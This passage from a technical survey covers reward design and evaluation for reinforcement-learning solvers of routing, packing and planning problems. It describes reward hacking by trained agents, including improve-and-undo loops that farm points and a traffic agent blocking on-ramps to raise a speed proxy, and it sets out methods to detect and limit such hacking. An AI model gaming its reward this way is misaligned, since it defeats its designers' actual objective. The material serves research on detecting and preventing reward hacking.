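where δ is smaller than any difference between two goal counts, so it can be 0.5. The extra terms telescope, and after n steps they total −δn/(n + 1). The penalty grows with every step but never reaches δ, so it can't outweigh a goal. It also flattens quickly. With δ = 0.5, a run of 100 steps loses only 0.04 more than a run of 10, and a run of 1,000 steps loses only 0.004 more than a run of 100. The gains add up to the number of goals satisfied at the end, so the formula gives the intended order only if the run ends on its best state.

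Shuhailo and colleagues compared nine training signals on nine planning domains from a 2023 competition. They kept the network and the training method (proximal policy optimisation for all but the preference-based signal) the same. The table gives the average share of problems solved:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping added to the final value | 41.6% |
| Final value only, at the last step | 40.4% |
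| Improvement reward | 39.5% |
| Final value with a charge per step | 39.1% |
| Order-preserving decay | 38.9% |
| Improvement reward with a charge per step | 38.6% |
| Best-so-far reward | 32.6% |
| Improvement divided by the current value | 28.1% |
| Preferences between pairs of runs | 23.5% |

The top six are close together, so the order-preserving formula brought no measurable benefit. Potential-based shaping solved the most problems but often produced much longer plans.

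The best-so-far reward did clearly worse than the improvement reward, the opposite of what Nägele and colleagues found in short runs. About two thirds of the difference comes from one domain, Transport, where agents trained with the best-so-far reward solved 31% of problems and those trained with the improvement reward solved 71%. Shuhailo and colleagues think the best-so-far reward favours local progress over reaching all the goals. It also doesn't penalise an agent for undoing a goal, although a plan counts as solved only when all the goals hold at once. The result shows that a reward can match its stated objective and still train agents poorly, but it may not carry over to routing solvers, where a user who keeps the best tour doesn't need several goals to hold at once.

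Dividing each change by the current value can let an agent accumulate reward by repeatedly making and undoing the same improvement. An agent that goes from one satisfied goal to two gains 1/1 = 1 and loses only 1/2 when it undoes the second goal, so each round trip yields 0.5. Dividing by the initial value avoids this because the denominator stays fixed.

### Comparing solutions with each other

A designer can compare finished solutions and reward the better ones, instead of rewarding progress along the way. Early work compared an agent's results with its own recent ones. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen et al., 2018) trained an agent to pack items into the smallest possible box. The agent gets +1 if its result beats a threshold, such as the 75th percentile of its last 250 results, and −1 if it falls short, with ties broken at random. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so it must keep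 doing better to earn the same reward.

On problems with ten items, agents trained with the ranked reward learned faster and produced better packings than agents trained with the unranked reward, at every threshold tested. This may be partly because the unranked reward differed so little between an optimal packing (1.0) and the next best (0.96). The 75th percentile threshold gave the best training results, but the 50th did better on problems with 20, 30 and 50 items.

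However, the threshold comes from different instances, so a good packing of a difficult set of items can score −1 and a poor packing of an easy set +1. Laterre and colleagues acknowledge that this adds significant noise. They tried having the agent solve each instance several times so that they could compare results on the same instance, but this brought no improvement, which they attribute to their instances being about equally difficult. The signal also doesn't measure how far a result is from the threshold. With a threshold of 20 km, a van policy that finds the 19 km tour half the time and otherwise returns 25 km scores 0 on average, while one that always returns 21 km scores −1, although its average tour is 1 km shorter.

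More recent methods compare solutions to the same instance. In *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, the agent builds several solutions to an instance, and the training program labels the better one in each pair by its true cost. The model of the agent's own preference is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α[log π(A) − log π(B)])

where π(A) is the probability that the agent builds solution A, α is a positive setting, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If the agent is equally likely to build either solution, the formula gives 0.5. Training raises the value for pairs in which A is cheaper, so the agent becomes more likely to build A and less likely to build B.

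Training on preference labels addresses a problem that grows as ordinary training succeeds. Policy gradient methods multiply each update by the solution's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds a baseline for the instance. Once nearly all of the agent's tours are good, the advantages are close to zero and learning slows. A preference label stays the same size however small the difference in cost between the two solutions. Unlike the logarithmic reward of Molinghen and colleagues, it is also the same whether distances are in kilometres or metres. And because the labels come from actual costs, they can't contradict each other, whereas human judgements can.

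The method can also use local search during training. The search slightly improves one of the agent's solutions and adds the old and new versions to the comparisons as a pair. The agent learns from the improvement, so it doesn't need the search later. The paper reports faster training and better solutions than existing reinforcement learning methods on the travelling salesman problem, vehicle routing and flow-shop scheduling.

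Comparing finished solutions rules out loops that earn reward along the way, but it discards how much better one solution is than the other. Suppose a network of limited capacity can learn to rank either 99 pairs of solutions that each differ by 0.01 km, or one pair that differs by 10 km. If every comparison counts equally, training favours the 99 pairs, although their differences total less than 1 km.

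Zhang restores some of this information by weighting each pair with

1 + λ × (difference in reward ÷ average difference in the batch)

If those 100 pairs form a batch and λ is 1, the 99 small comparisons together weigh slightly more than the large one, at 108 against 92. With λ = 2, the large one outweighs them by 183 to 117. The weighting therefore helps only if λ is large enough. Zhang shows that it brings the updates closer to those of policy gradients, which scale with the difference, but does not claim that this guarantees better results. In tests on orienteering, two prize-collecting versions of the travelling salesman problem and the knapsack problem, the weighted method beat both unweighted preferences and policy gradients across a wide range of problem sizes.

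*BOPO* (2025) also uses the objective values to guide training and builds its pairs around the best solution found for each instance. *APO2CS* (2026) makes the same criticism of equal labels and adds that they arrive only after the agent has finished its solutions. It therefore also compares partial solutions, so that preferences can guide decisions during construction.

### Training on the cost of the finished solution

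The best evidence that closing the gap improves solutions comes from solvers that learn by imitation. They produce a heatmap, which gives each link between two cities a probability of belonging to the best tour. A simple program, the decoder, then turns the heatmap into a valid tour. The usual training loss measures how closely the heatmap matches a known optimal tour. This imitation loss is another proxy for tour length, and it ignores the decoder.

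A tour's resemblance to the optimum can be a misleading guide to its length. In the van's instance, the optimum is 2-1-4-3, at 19 km. The tour 1-4-2-3 shares only two of its five links with the optimum, but at 21 km it is shorter than the 23 km tour 1-2-4-3, which shares three.

Song, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *CADO*, measured this mismatch on DIFUSCO, a strong solver trained by imitation. A lower imitation loss usually meant fewer wrong links in the decoded tour, but the number of wrong links had almost no correlation with the tour's cost. When they kept the same heatmaps but replaced DIFUSCO's decoder with a simpler one, the optimality gap rose from 1.62% to 2.32%.

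CADO starts with DIFUSCO's imitation-trained network and trains it further with reinforcement learning. DIFUSCO produces a heatmap by removing noise from a random start in several steps. CADO treats each step as an action. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is minus the cost of the decoded solution.

During this second stage, the gap on a set of maximum independent set problems fell from 0.6% to 0.25%, even though the imitation loss, which is the proxy here, rose. For these problems, the gap is the percentage by which the independent set found falls short of the best known size. The table gives the gaps without additional search.

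| Problem | Imitation (DIFUSCO) | 50% more imitation | Cost only, from scratch | Imitation, then cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, 500 cities | 11.2% | 10.1% | 18.0% | 3.0% |
| Routing, 1,000 cities | 11.2% | 12.3% | 17.5% | 6.1% |
| Independent set, SATLIB graphs | 0.33% | 0.29% | 0.88% | 0.16% |
| Independent set, random graphs | 18.5% | 12.4% | 26.4% | 4.3% |

More imitation training helped little or made results worse on the routing problems, so the improvement doesn't simply come from longer training. With additional search, which repairs many of the imitation solver's mistakes, CADO's advantage is smaller in routing but still large on the random graphs. DIFUSCO's gap with search was 1.86% on 1,000 cities and 18.53% on the random graphs, compared with 0.88% and 2.78% for CADO.

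Even with the true objective as its reward, training from scratch did worse than imitation in every row. A reward given once at the end seems to work here only because imitation has already taught the network to produce reasonable solutions. Imitation requires a set of solved instances, which reinforcement learning normally doesn't need.

The training solutions need not be optimal. When Song and colleagues used training tours that were on average 1.36% longer than optimal, DIFUSCO's gap on 100-city problems was 11.84% and CADO's was 1.86%. A version of CADO that subtracts the length of each training tour from the length of the agent's tour had a gap of 1.71%. Because the subtracted number is fixed for each instance, it does not change which policy is best, but it reduces the noise caused by differences in tour length between instances.

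### Constraining the optimiser

A designer can also keep a flawed reward and limit its effect on training. Lee and colleagues proposed HEPO, which trains one policy on the heuristic reward alone and another on the sum of the task and heuristic rewards, and requires the second to do at least as well on the task as the first.

HEPO trains two policies. The first maximises the expected heuristic return H, and the second maximises (1 + α)J + H, where J is the expected task return. The weight α rises when the second policy does worse on the task than the first, and falls towards zero when it does better. Each policy collects half of the training data and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more data than ordinary training.

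On the 29 robot tasks, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained only on the benchmarks' carefully designed heuristic rewards. Potential-based shaping did no better than training on the task reward alone, although it is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to design rewards for a robot that opens a cabinet. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward, HEPO scored 0.94 with the students' rewards, compared with 0.44 for training on those rewards alone. Two of the students gave a distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet.

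HEPO would suit a case like Kallestad's long runs, where the count reward did better than the cost-based one. With the count reward as the heuristic and the best-so-far reward as the task reward, its condition would require solutions at least as good as those of the count-reward agents. However, Lee and colleagues did not test HEPO on routing or scheduling.

That condition would not necessarily stop a loop. Suppose looping earns 1,000 more points than an honest search that ends at a cost 50 km lower. The agent prefers the honest search only if (1 + α) × 50 exceeds 1,000, so α must exceed 19. But α rises only while the agent does worse than the heuristic policy. If both policies loop and reach the same cost, the condition is met and α stays the same. Lee and colleagues also note that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. EIPO, an earlier method for exploration bonuses, compares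 the agent with a policy trained only on the task reward. For ECO-DQN, that would be an agent trained without the bonus.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead keep the agent close to a reference policy. They reason that a proxy usually correlates with the true reward in the situations the designer had in mind, but that the correlation breaks down when training takes the agent into other situations. In their traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. An agent trained to maximise it learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway could go faster.

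They proved a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under that policy. χ² measures how much the trained policy differs from the reference policy in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 1. If χ² is 16 instead, the lower bound is negative, so an improvement in true reward is no longer guaranteed. The training method therefore subtracts a penalty for differing from the reference policy, and the penalty is larger when the correlation is weak.

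In all five test settings, the agent trained without the penalty did worse than the reference policy on the true reward, and the agent trained with it did better. In the traffic simulation, the true reward was −57,380 without the penalty, −2,280 for the reference policy and −1,150 with the penalty. A penalty that compared only action probabilities worked less well, because small changes in behaviour can lead to very different situations over a long run. None of the five settings was a combinatorial problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* argues that the worst-case guarantee is weak, and trains against the least favourable reward that still has the assumed correlation. It reports better worst-case results in five similar settings.

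In routing, a designer can calculate the true cost of every run, so a bound on that cost adds little. The penalty may also be too small to stop an agent from repeatedly worsening and repairing a solution, because both are ordinary steps in a search. If these steps take up a quarter of the reference policy's time and all of the looping agent's, with the same relative frequencies, χ² is only 3.

The method suits chip placement better because the true cost takes hours to compute. However, the proxy must already correlate positively with the true cost, and staying close to a conventional placer can't make wirelength a useful predictor of timing. Chen and Han's timing estimate after approximate routing would be a more suitable proxy.

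### The designs compared

The guarantees in the table assume no discounting unless the table says otherwise.

| Design | Guarantee | Feedback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage improvement on the initial solution | Matches the final or best-so-far cost on each instance if the step rewards telescope | Every step, or every new best | Better than count points on pickup and delivery (Sivakumaran) |
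| Bonus below 1/T of a unit of cost | A cheaper best solution always gives a run the higher return | Frequent but very weak | Calculation only |
| Bonus that fades to zero | True objective at the end of training | Frequent at first, then sparse | Mixed results on robot tasks, none combinatorial (Lee and colleagues) |
| Order-preserving decay | Ranks runs by final value, then by length | Every step | No better than simpler rewards in planning (Shuhailo and colleagues) |
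| Ranking against recent results | None for the average cost | Once per solution, noisy if instances differ in difficulty | Better than the unranked reward on bin packing (Laterre and colleagues) |
| Preferences on the same instance | Always favours the cheaper solution of a pair, but equal labels ignore by how much | One label per pair of solutions | Better than policy gradients on routing and scheduling; size weighting helped on selective problems (Zhang) |
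| Imitation, then the decoded cost | Reward equals minus the true cost | Once per solution, after a start from solved instances | Large reductions in the gap on routing and independent set (Song and colleagues) |
| HEPO | Aims to do at least as well on the task as the heuristic policy | As frequent as the heuristic reward | Robot tasks only (Lee and colleagues) |
| Staying close to a reference policy | Lower bound on the true gain, given a positive correlation; holds with discounting | As frequent as the proxy | Five settings, none combinatorial (Laidlaw and colleagues) |

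## What to measure during training

A computer can usually calculate the cost of a solution exactly, so the designer of a solver can measure a mismatch directly by recording both the return and the cost throughout training. Few of the studies described so far plot the two together.

### Cost on held-out instances

The basic measurement uses checkpoints, copies of the policy saved at regular intervals. The designer runs each checkpoint on validation instances, which the agent never trains on, and records the return and the lowest cost found in each run. The return should use the training discount factor, because the agent maximises the return discounted at that rate. Starting every checkpoint from the same solutions removes one source of noise from the comparison.

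The final cost is also worth recording if the agent trains on the improvement reward. A growing gap between the final and best-so-far costs means that the agent is optimising something other than the solution the user keeps.

To help tell reward hacking from poor transfer, the checkpoints can also be run on some training instances. An agent that transfers poorly still lowers the cost on these instances, while one that hacks the reward raises it there too.

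An exact solver can find the optimum on small instances, so the designer can measure the true gap. But small instances can be too easy to separate good policies from bad ones. With 18 requests, for example, DRLH and random choice both reached a gap of 0.00%. The validation set therefore also needs larger instances, where the designer has to measure the gap from the best known cost instead of the optimum.

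Best known costs go out of date as solvers find better solutions. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) compared routing solvers on 212 instances, and the runs improved 54 of the best known costs. If a designer updates these values during training, a later checkpoint can appear worse than an equally good earlier one. It is safer to keep the reference values fixed until training ends and accept a negative gap when the agent beats one.

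The cost calculation also needs an independent check. In the same study, one version of the commercial solver Hexaly used simplified travel times. Over 1,760 runs it produced 96,312 solutions that broke the constraints of the real problem, and eight runs never produced a valid solution. An agent trained against such a simplification could learn to exploit it, and neither the return nor the reported cost would reveal the problem.

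### The primal gap and the primal integral

The cost at the end of a run doesn't tell a designer how quickly the solver got there. Berthold, in *Measuring the impact of primal heuristics*, introduced a measure that covers the whole run. It starts from the primal gap:

primal gap = |f − f\*| ÷ max(f, f\*)

Here f is the best-so-far cost and f\* is the optimal or best known cost. For positive costs, the primal gap lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 until the solver has a valid solution. The van's 21 km tour has a primal gap of 2/21, or 9.5%, compared with an ordinary gap of 10.5%. The two measures differ more for worse solutions; a tour twice as long as the optimum has an ordinary gap of 100% and a primal gap of 50%.

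The primal integral is the sum of each primal gap multiplied by how long it lasted. Dividing the integral by the run time gives the average primal gap. *Introduction and Concepts*, a textbook chapter, interprets this average as the expected solution quality if the user stops the solver at an arbitrary moment. The chapter prefers this average to the time needed to reach a chosen gap, because the choice of gap is arbitrary.

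Suppose each of the van's six steps takes one second. The table adds a third run, which swaps customers 1 and 3 at the first step, reaches a 21 km tour and never improves on it.

| Run | Best-so-far cost during each second | Average primal gap | Tour the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 25, 23, 21, 21, 21, 19 | 11.7% | 19 km |
| Back-and-forth | 25, 23, 21, 21, 21, 21 | 13.2% | 21 km |
| One good swap | 25, 21, 21, 21, 21, 21 | 11.9% | 21 km |

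The detour run and the one-swap run have almost the same average, although only the detour run finds the optimum. If the runs stopped after five seconds, the one-swap run would have the better average, at 12.4% against 14.0% for the detour run.

Rascoussier and colleagues found the same problem in practice, using a variant of the integral that divides by the sum of the two costs. In 12 of 100 pairwise comparisons, the solvers had similar average scores but clearly different final gaps or success rates. In the most extreme case, one solver came within 1% of the best known cost in every run and the other never did, yet their scores differed by less than 0.005. Rascoussier and colleagues recommend reporting the integral alongside the final gap, the average curve over time and the share of runs that reach a target.

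They also warn about scoring rules with a cut-off. One such rule, which RL4CO adopted from a routing competition, gives the same worst score to every solution 10% or more above the reference. Of their 8,800 runs, 996 received that score. During training, such a rule would hide all progress until the agent got within 10% of the reference.

The best measure for choosing between checkpoints depends on the user. The integral suits someone who may have to interrupt the solver, while the final best-so-far cost suits someone who always lets it finish.

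### Splitting the return into its terms

When the return rises but the cost doesn't fall, the designer needs to know where the extra reward came from. Most rewards in this field are sums of a few terms, so the program can keep a separate total for each. For Kallestad's points, it would keep separate totals for new bests, other improvements and accepted solutions that bring no improvement. For ECO-DQN, the totals would show that the touring agent on the ring of 20 vertices gets its entire return from the bonus for new local optima.

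The next table is an invented example that uses Kallestad's points, no discounting and runs of 1,000 steps. The numbers are averages over the validation instances, with costs scaled so that the best known cost of every instance is 100. The last row gives the results of choosing operators at random.

| Checkpoint | Points for new bests | Points for other improvements | Points for acceptance | Return | Best-so-far cost |
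|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 180 | 120 | 500 | 112 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 750 | 106 |
| 3 | 350 | 450 | 200 | 1,000 | 103 |
| 4 | 250 | 840 | 310 | 1,400 | 105 |
| 5 | 150 | 1,260 | 440 | 1,850 | 108 |
| Random choice | 275 | 285 | 140 | 700 | 107 |

The return rises at every checkpoint, but the cost falls only until checkpoint 3. Between checkpoints 3 and 5, the return grows by 850 points. The reward from new best solutions falls by 200, while the reward from other improvements rises by 810 and the reward from acceptance rises by 240. These two increases roughly match the pattern of an agent that repeatedly worsens and repairs its solution, which earns three improvement points for each acceptance point. At checkpoint 5, the agent makes 440 accepted steps without improvement and 450 improving steps, only 30 of which find a new best solution.

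The designer should keep checkpoint 3, with a gap of 3%. Someone who looked only at the return would keep checkpoint 5, which is worse than random choice.

The split can mislead a designer who does not also check the cost. If the agent starts earning fewer points for new bests, it may be finding larger improvements in fewer steps, which is good for the user.

### Rank correlation between return and cost

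A single number can summarise how well the return tracks the cost. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how a reward and a discount factor rank pairs of runs with how a person ranks them. In a solver, the cost can take the person's place. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

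coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in which the run with the higher return has the lower cost, and Q is the number in which it has the higher cost. X counts the pairs with equal returns but different costs, and Y the pairs with equal costs but different returns. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite.

The same formula works for checkpoint averages. The five checkpoints form ten pairs. Checkpoint 1 has the lowest return and the highest cost, so its four pairs all agree, as do the pairs 2–3 and 2–4. The pairs 2–5, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5 disagree. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

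The value of 0.2 averages over two opposite phases, so the reward wrongly appears weak but harmless. The coefficient is 1 for checkpoints 1 to 3 and −1 for checkpoints 3 to 5. Calculating it over a moving window of recent checkpoints is therefore better. The window needs more than three checkpoints, because three in random order give −1 one time in six.

The designer can also calculate the coefficient across single runs, which provides far more data. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for reward functions learned by five methods on three simulated robot tasks, using the runs from training. The values ranged from −0.01 to 0.88. One method scored 0.88 on one task and 0.35 on another, so a good result on one problem is weak evidence of a good result on another.

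The designer should compare single runs only when they are on the same instance. Large instances tend to have higher costs and more improvements to find, so pooling all sizes can make a sound reward look misaligned. Small instances produce many ties. If eight of ten runs reach the optimum, at most 17 of the 45 pairs differ in cost.

Even with a high coefficient across runs, a reward such as the squared fall in cost can rank policies wrongly. The coefficient also covers only behaviour the agent has already tried, and further training may produce new behaviour.

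### Signs of a loop in the search log

Loops also leave traces in the record of each search. The simplest check is to store every solution visited and count how often the agent returns to one. An agent that wanders through new solutions escapes this check, so two other measures are useful. One divides the sum of all falls in the current cost by the fall in the best-so-far cost. The other is the share of the return that the agent earns after its last new best. The table applies all three to the van's runs, with 1 point for each step that lowers the current cost:

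| | Detour run | Back-and-forth run |
|---|---|---|
| Moves back to an earlier solution | 1 | 4 |
| All falls ÷ fall in the best-so-far cost | 8/6 ≈ 1.3 | 8/4 = 2 |
| Points earned after the last new best | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

If the back-and-forth run lasted 1,000 steps, its decreases in tour length would total 1,002 km, about 250 times the 4 km by which it shortened the tour.

None of these measures has a natural threshold. A search has to undo some of its progress to escape local optima, and on a small instance the agent may harmlessly earn most of its points after finding the optimum. The designer can compare the values with those from an earlier checkpoint, or from a policy that chooses actions at random under the same acceptance rule.

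Operator frequencies are more useful for detecting an agent that has settled on one action, as the OneMax agents did, than for detecting a loop that alternates between disruptive and repairing operators, which can have the same frequencies as a good search. Recording the order of the operators and the result of each step gives more information. Molinghen and colleagues plotted this for a routing instance with 24 cities. Under the rule that picks the operator with the best average improvement per second, the search kept attempting to insert missing cities whenever possible and used the other operators only once the tour was complete, because the penalty for a missing city outweighed every saving in distance.

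### Why random choice belongs in every comparison

A falling objective value during training doesn't show that the agent has learned anything useful, because a solver with good operators finds good solutions even if it picks the operators at random. The best evidence for this comes from adaptive large neighbourhood search. In *Meta-analysis of metaheuristics*, Turkeš, Sörensen and Hvattum (2021) combined results from many studies to measure how much its adaptive weights help.

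Turkeš and colleagues identified 134 studies, of which 63 met their criteria, and obtained data for 25 implementations. Each comparison ran the same solver twice, once with its usual settings and once with the rate at which the weights respond set to zero, so that every operator kept its initial weight. These initial weights were usually equal. Adapting the weights improved results by an average of 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.07% to 0.22%). They conclude that the adaptive layer adds considerable complexity and is worth using only in very specific situations.

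Adaptation made some implementations worse. *Data for a meta-analysis of the adaptive layer* (Turkeš, Sörensen and colleagues, 2020) includes a truck routing solver tested on three instances. Adaptation improved the result on one and worsened it on two, for an average change of −0.08%.

A trained agent that beats ordinary ALNS may therefore have beaten a method barely better than random choice. Molinghen and colleagues point out that several earlier studies of reinforcement learning in local search never compared their agents with random choice.

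Random choice can also serve as the reference policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking. In the invented example, checkpoint 5 meets this definition because it has a higher return than random choice (1,850 against 700) but also a higher cost (108 against 107). Checkpoint 4 doesn't meet it, although its cost has already begun to rise.

The random-choice baseline needs the same operators, acceptance rule and starting solutions as the agent. The two should be compared over equal numbers of steps and also over equal computing time, because random choice doesn't run a neural network and can take more steps in the same time.

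### The point where more training starts to hurt

The rise in cost after checkpoint 3 is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often this happens. They used small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, where they could calculate the true and proxy rewards exactly. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random, mixed it with a second random reward in varying proportions to create proxies, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength.

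They measure the damage by the normalised drop height. They scale the true return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtract its value at full optimisation strength from its highest value at any strength. A return that peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6 has a drop of 0.2. A drop occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Drops tended to be larger and start earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. The number of states had no significant effect.

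That percentage is not an estimate of how often a solver's reward will fail, because designers don't choose their proxies at random. The result for the number of states also doesn't settle whether small instances are riskier, because the suspected cause of that risk is a long horizon with few improvements left to find.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. At first, training can change these frequencies in whatever direction raises the proxy return fastest, and if the proxy is at all aligned, the true return rises too. Once some frequencies reach their limits, training has to move along the boundary of the possible frequencies, which may lower the true return. In a solver, a similar change could happen once the agent has learned the easy ways of finding new best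 solutions and can gain more points only by using search steps to repeat a loop.

The explanation leads to a stopping rule. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, where 0° means that they rank all policies identically. Training should stop as soon as

gain in proxy return ÷ change in visit frequencies < sin(θ) × S

where S is the fastest rate of gain that the proxy allows in any direction. With θ = 30°, training stops when the rate falls below half of S. With θ = 90°, it stops almost immediately.

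The rule prevented a drop in every case tested, but it is pessimistic because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The guarantee also no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the assumed limit, θ. Finally, the designer has to know the visit frequencies, which can only be estimated from sample runs when the solver has a huge number of states.

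A designer doesn't need this rule when calculating the cost takes little compute. The designer can instead compare the costs of saved checkpoints, which requires neither the angle nor the visit frequencies. Training can also continue past a temporary rise in cost, because the earlier policy is saved.

The rule is more relevant when the true reward is slow to calculate, but a weak proxy limits its value there too. The near-zero correlation between macro wirelength and chip timing suggests an angle close to 90°, at which the rule would stop training almost immediately. Karwowski and colleagues also describe a version in which the designer evaluates the true reward only when the rule stops training, uses the result to improve the proxy and narrow the angle, and then resumes training. They prove that this process ends at the best policy, but they didn't test it.

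### Choosing a checkpoint by cost

Picking the checkpoint with the lowest measured average distance favours checkpoints that measured low by chance. If 250 checkpoints are equally good and each one's average distance has a standard error of 1 km, the lowest of the 250 averages will typically be about 2.8 km below the true value.

Nguyen and colleagues used a procedure that reduces this error on OneMax, where training often diverged after the agent had found a good policy. They saved the policy every 2,000 training steps, giving 250 policies per run, and tested each with 100 random seeds. They then tested the best five with 1,000 seeds and kept the one that scored best. Using ten times as many seeds reduces the standard error to about 0.32 km in the example above. If the second test uses new seeds, the best-scoring of five equally good policies will look only about 0.4 km better than it is.

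Using more seeds reduces the effect of chance differences between runs, but not the effect of which validation instances were chosen. A checkpoint may do well on those 50 delivery rounds and worse on the next 50. Suppose the difference in cost between checkpoints 3 and 4 varies across instances with a standard deviation of 8. With 50 instances, the average difference of 2 has a standard error of 1.1, so the choice is uncertain. With 200 instances, the standard error is 0.57, and the choice is fairly safe. The designer should then measure the chosen checkpoint on a third set of instances, not used for training or selection, and report that result.

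When the true objective is slow to compute, the designer can check only a sample of solutions. Chen and Han report 3.7 hours per chip placement, so testing five placements from each of 20 checkpoints would take about 15 days on one machine. Their timing estimate after approximate routing would take only 20 hours for all 100 placements, so a designer could use it to discard most checkpoints and run the full process only on the last few. With so few full measurements, a modest worsening in the true objective could easily go unnoticed.
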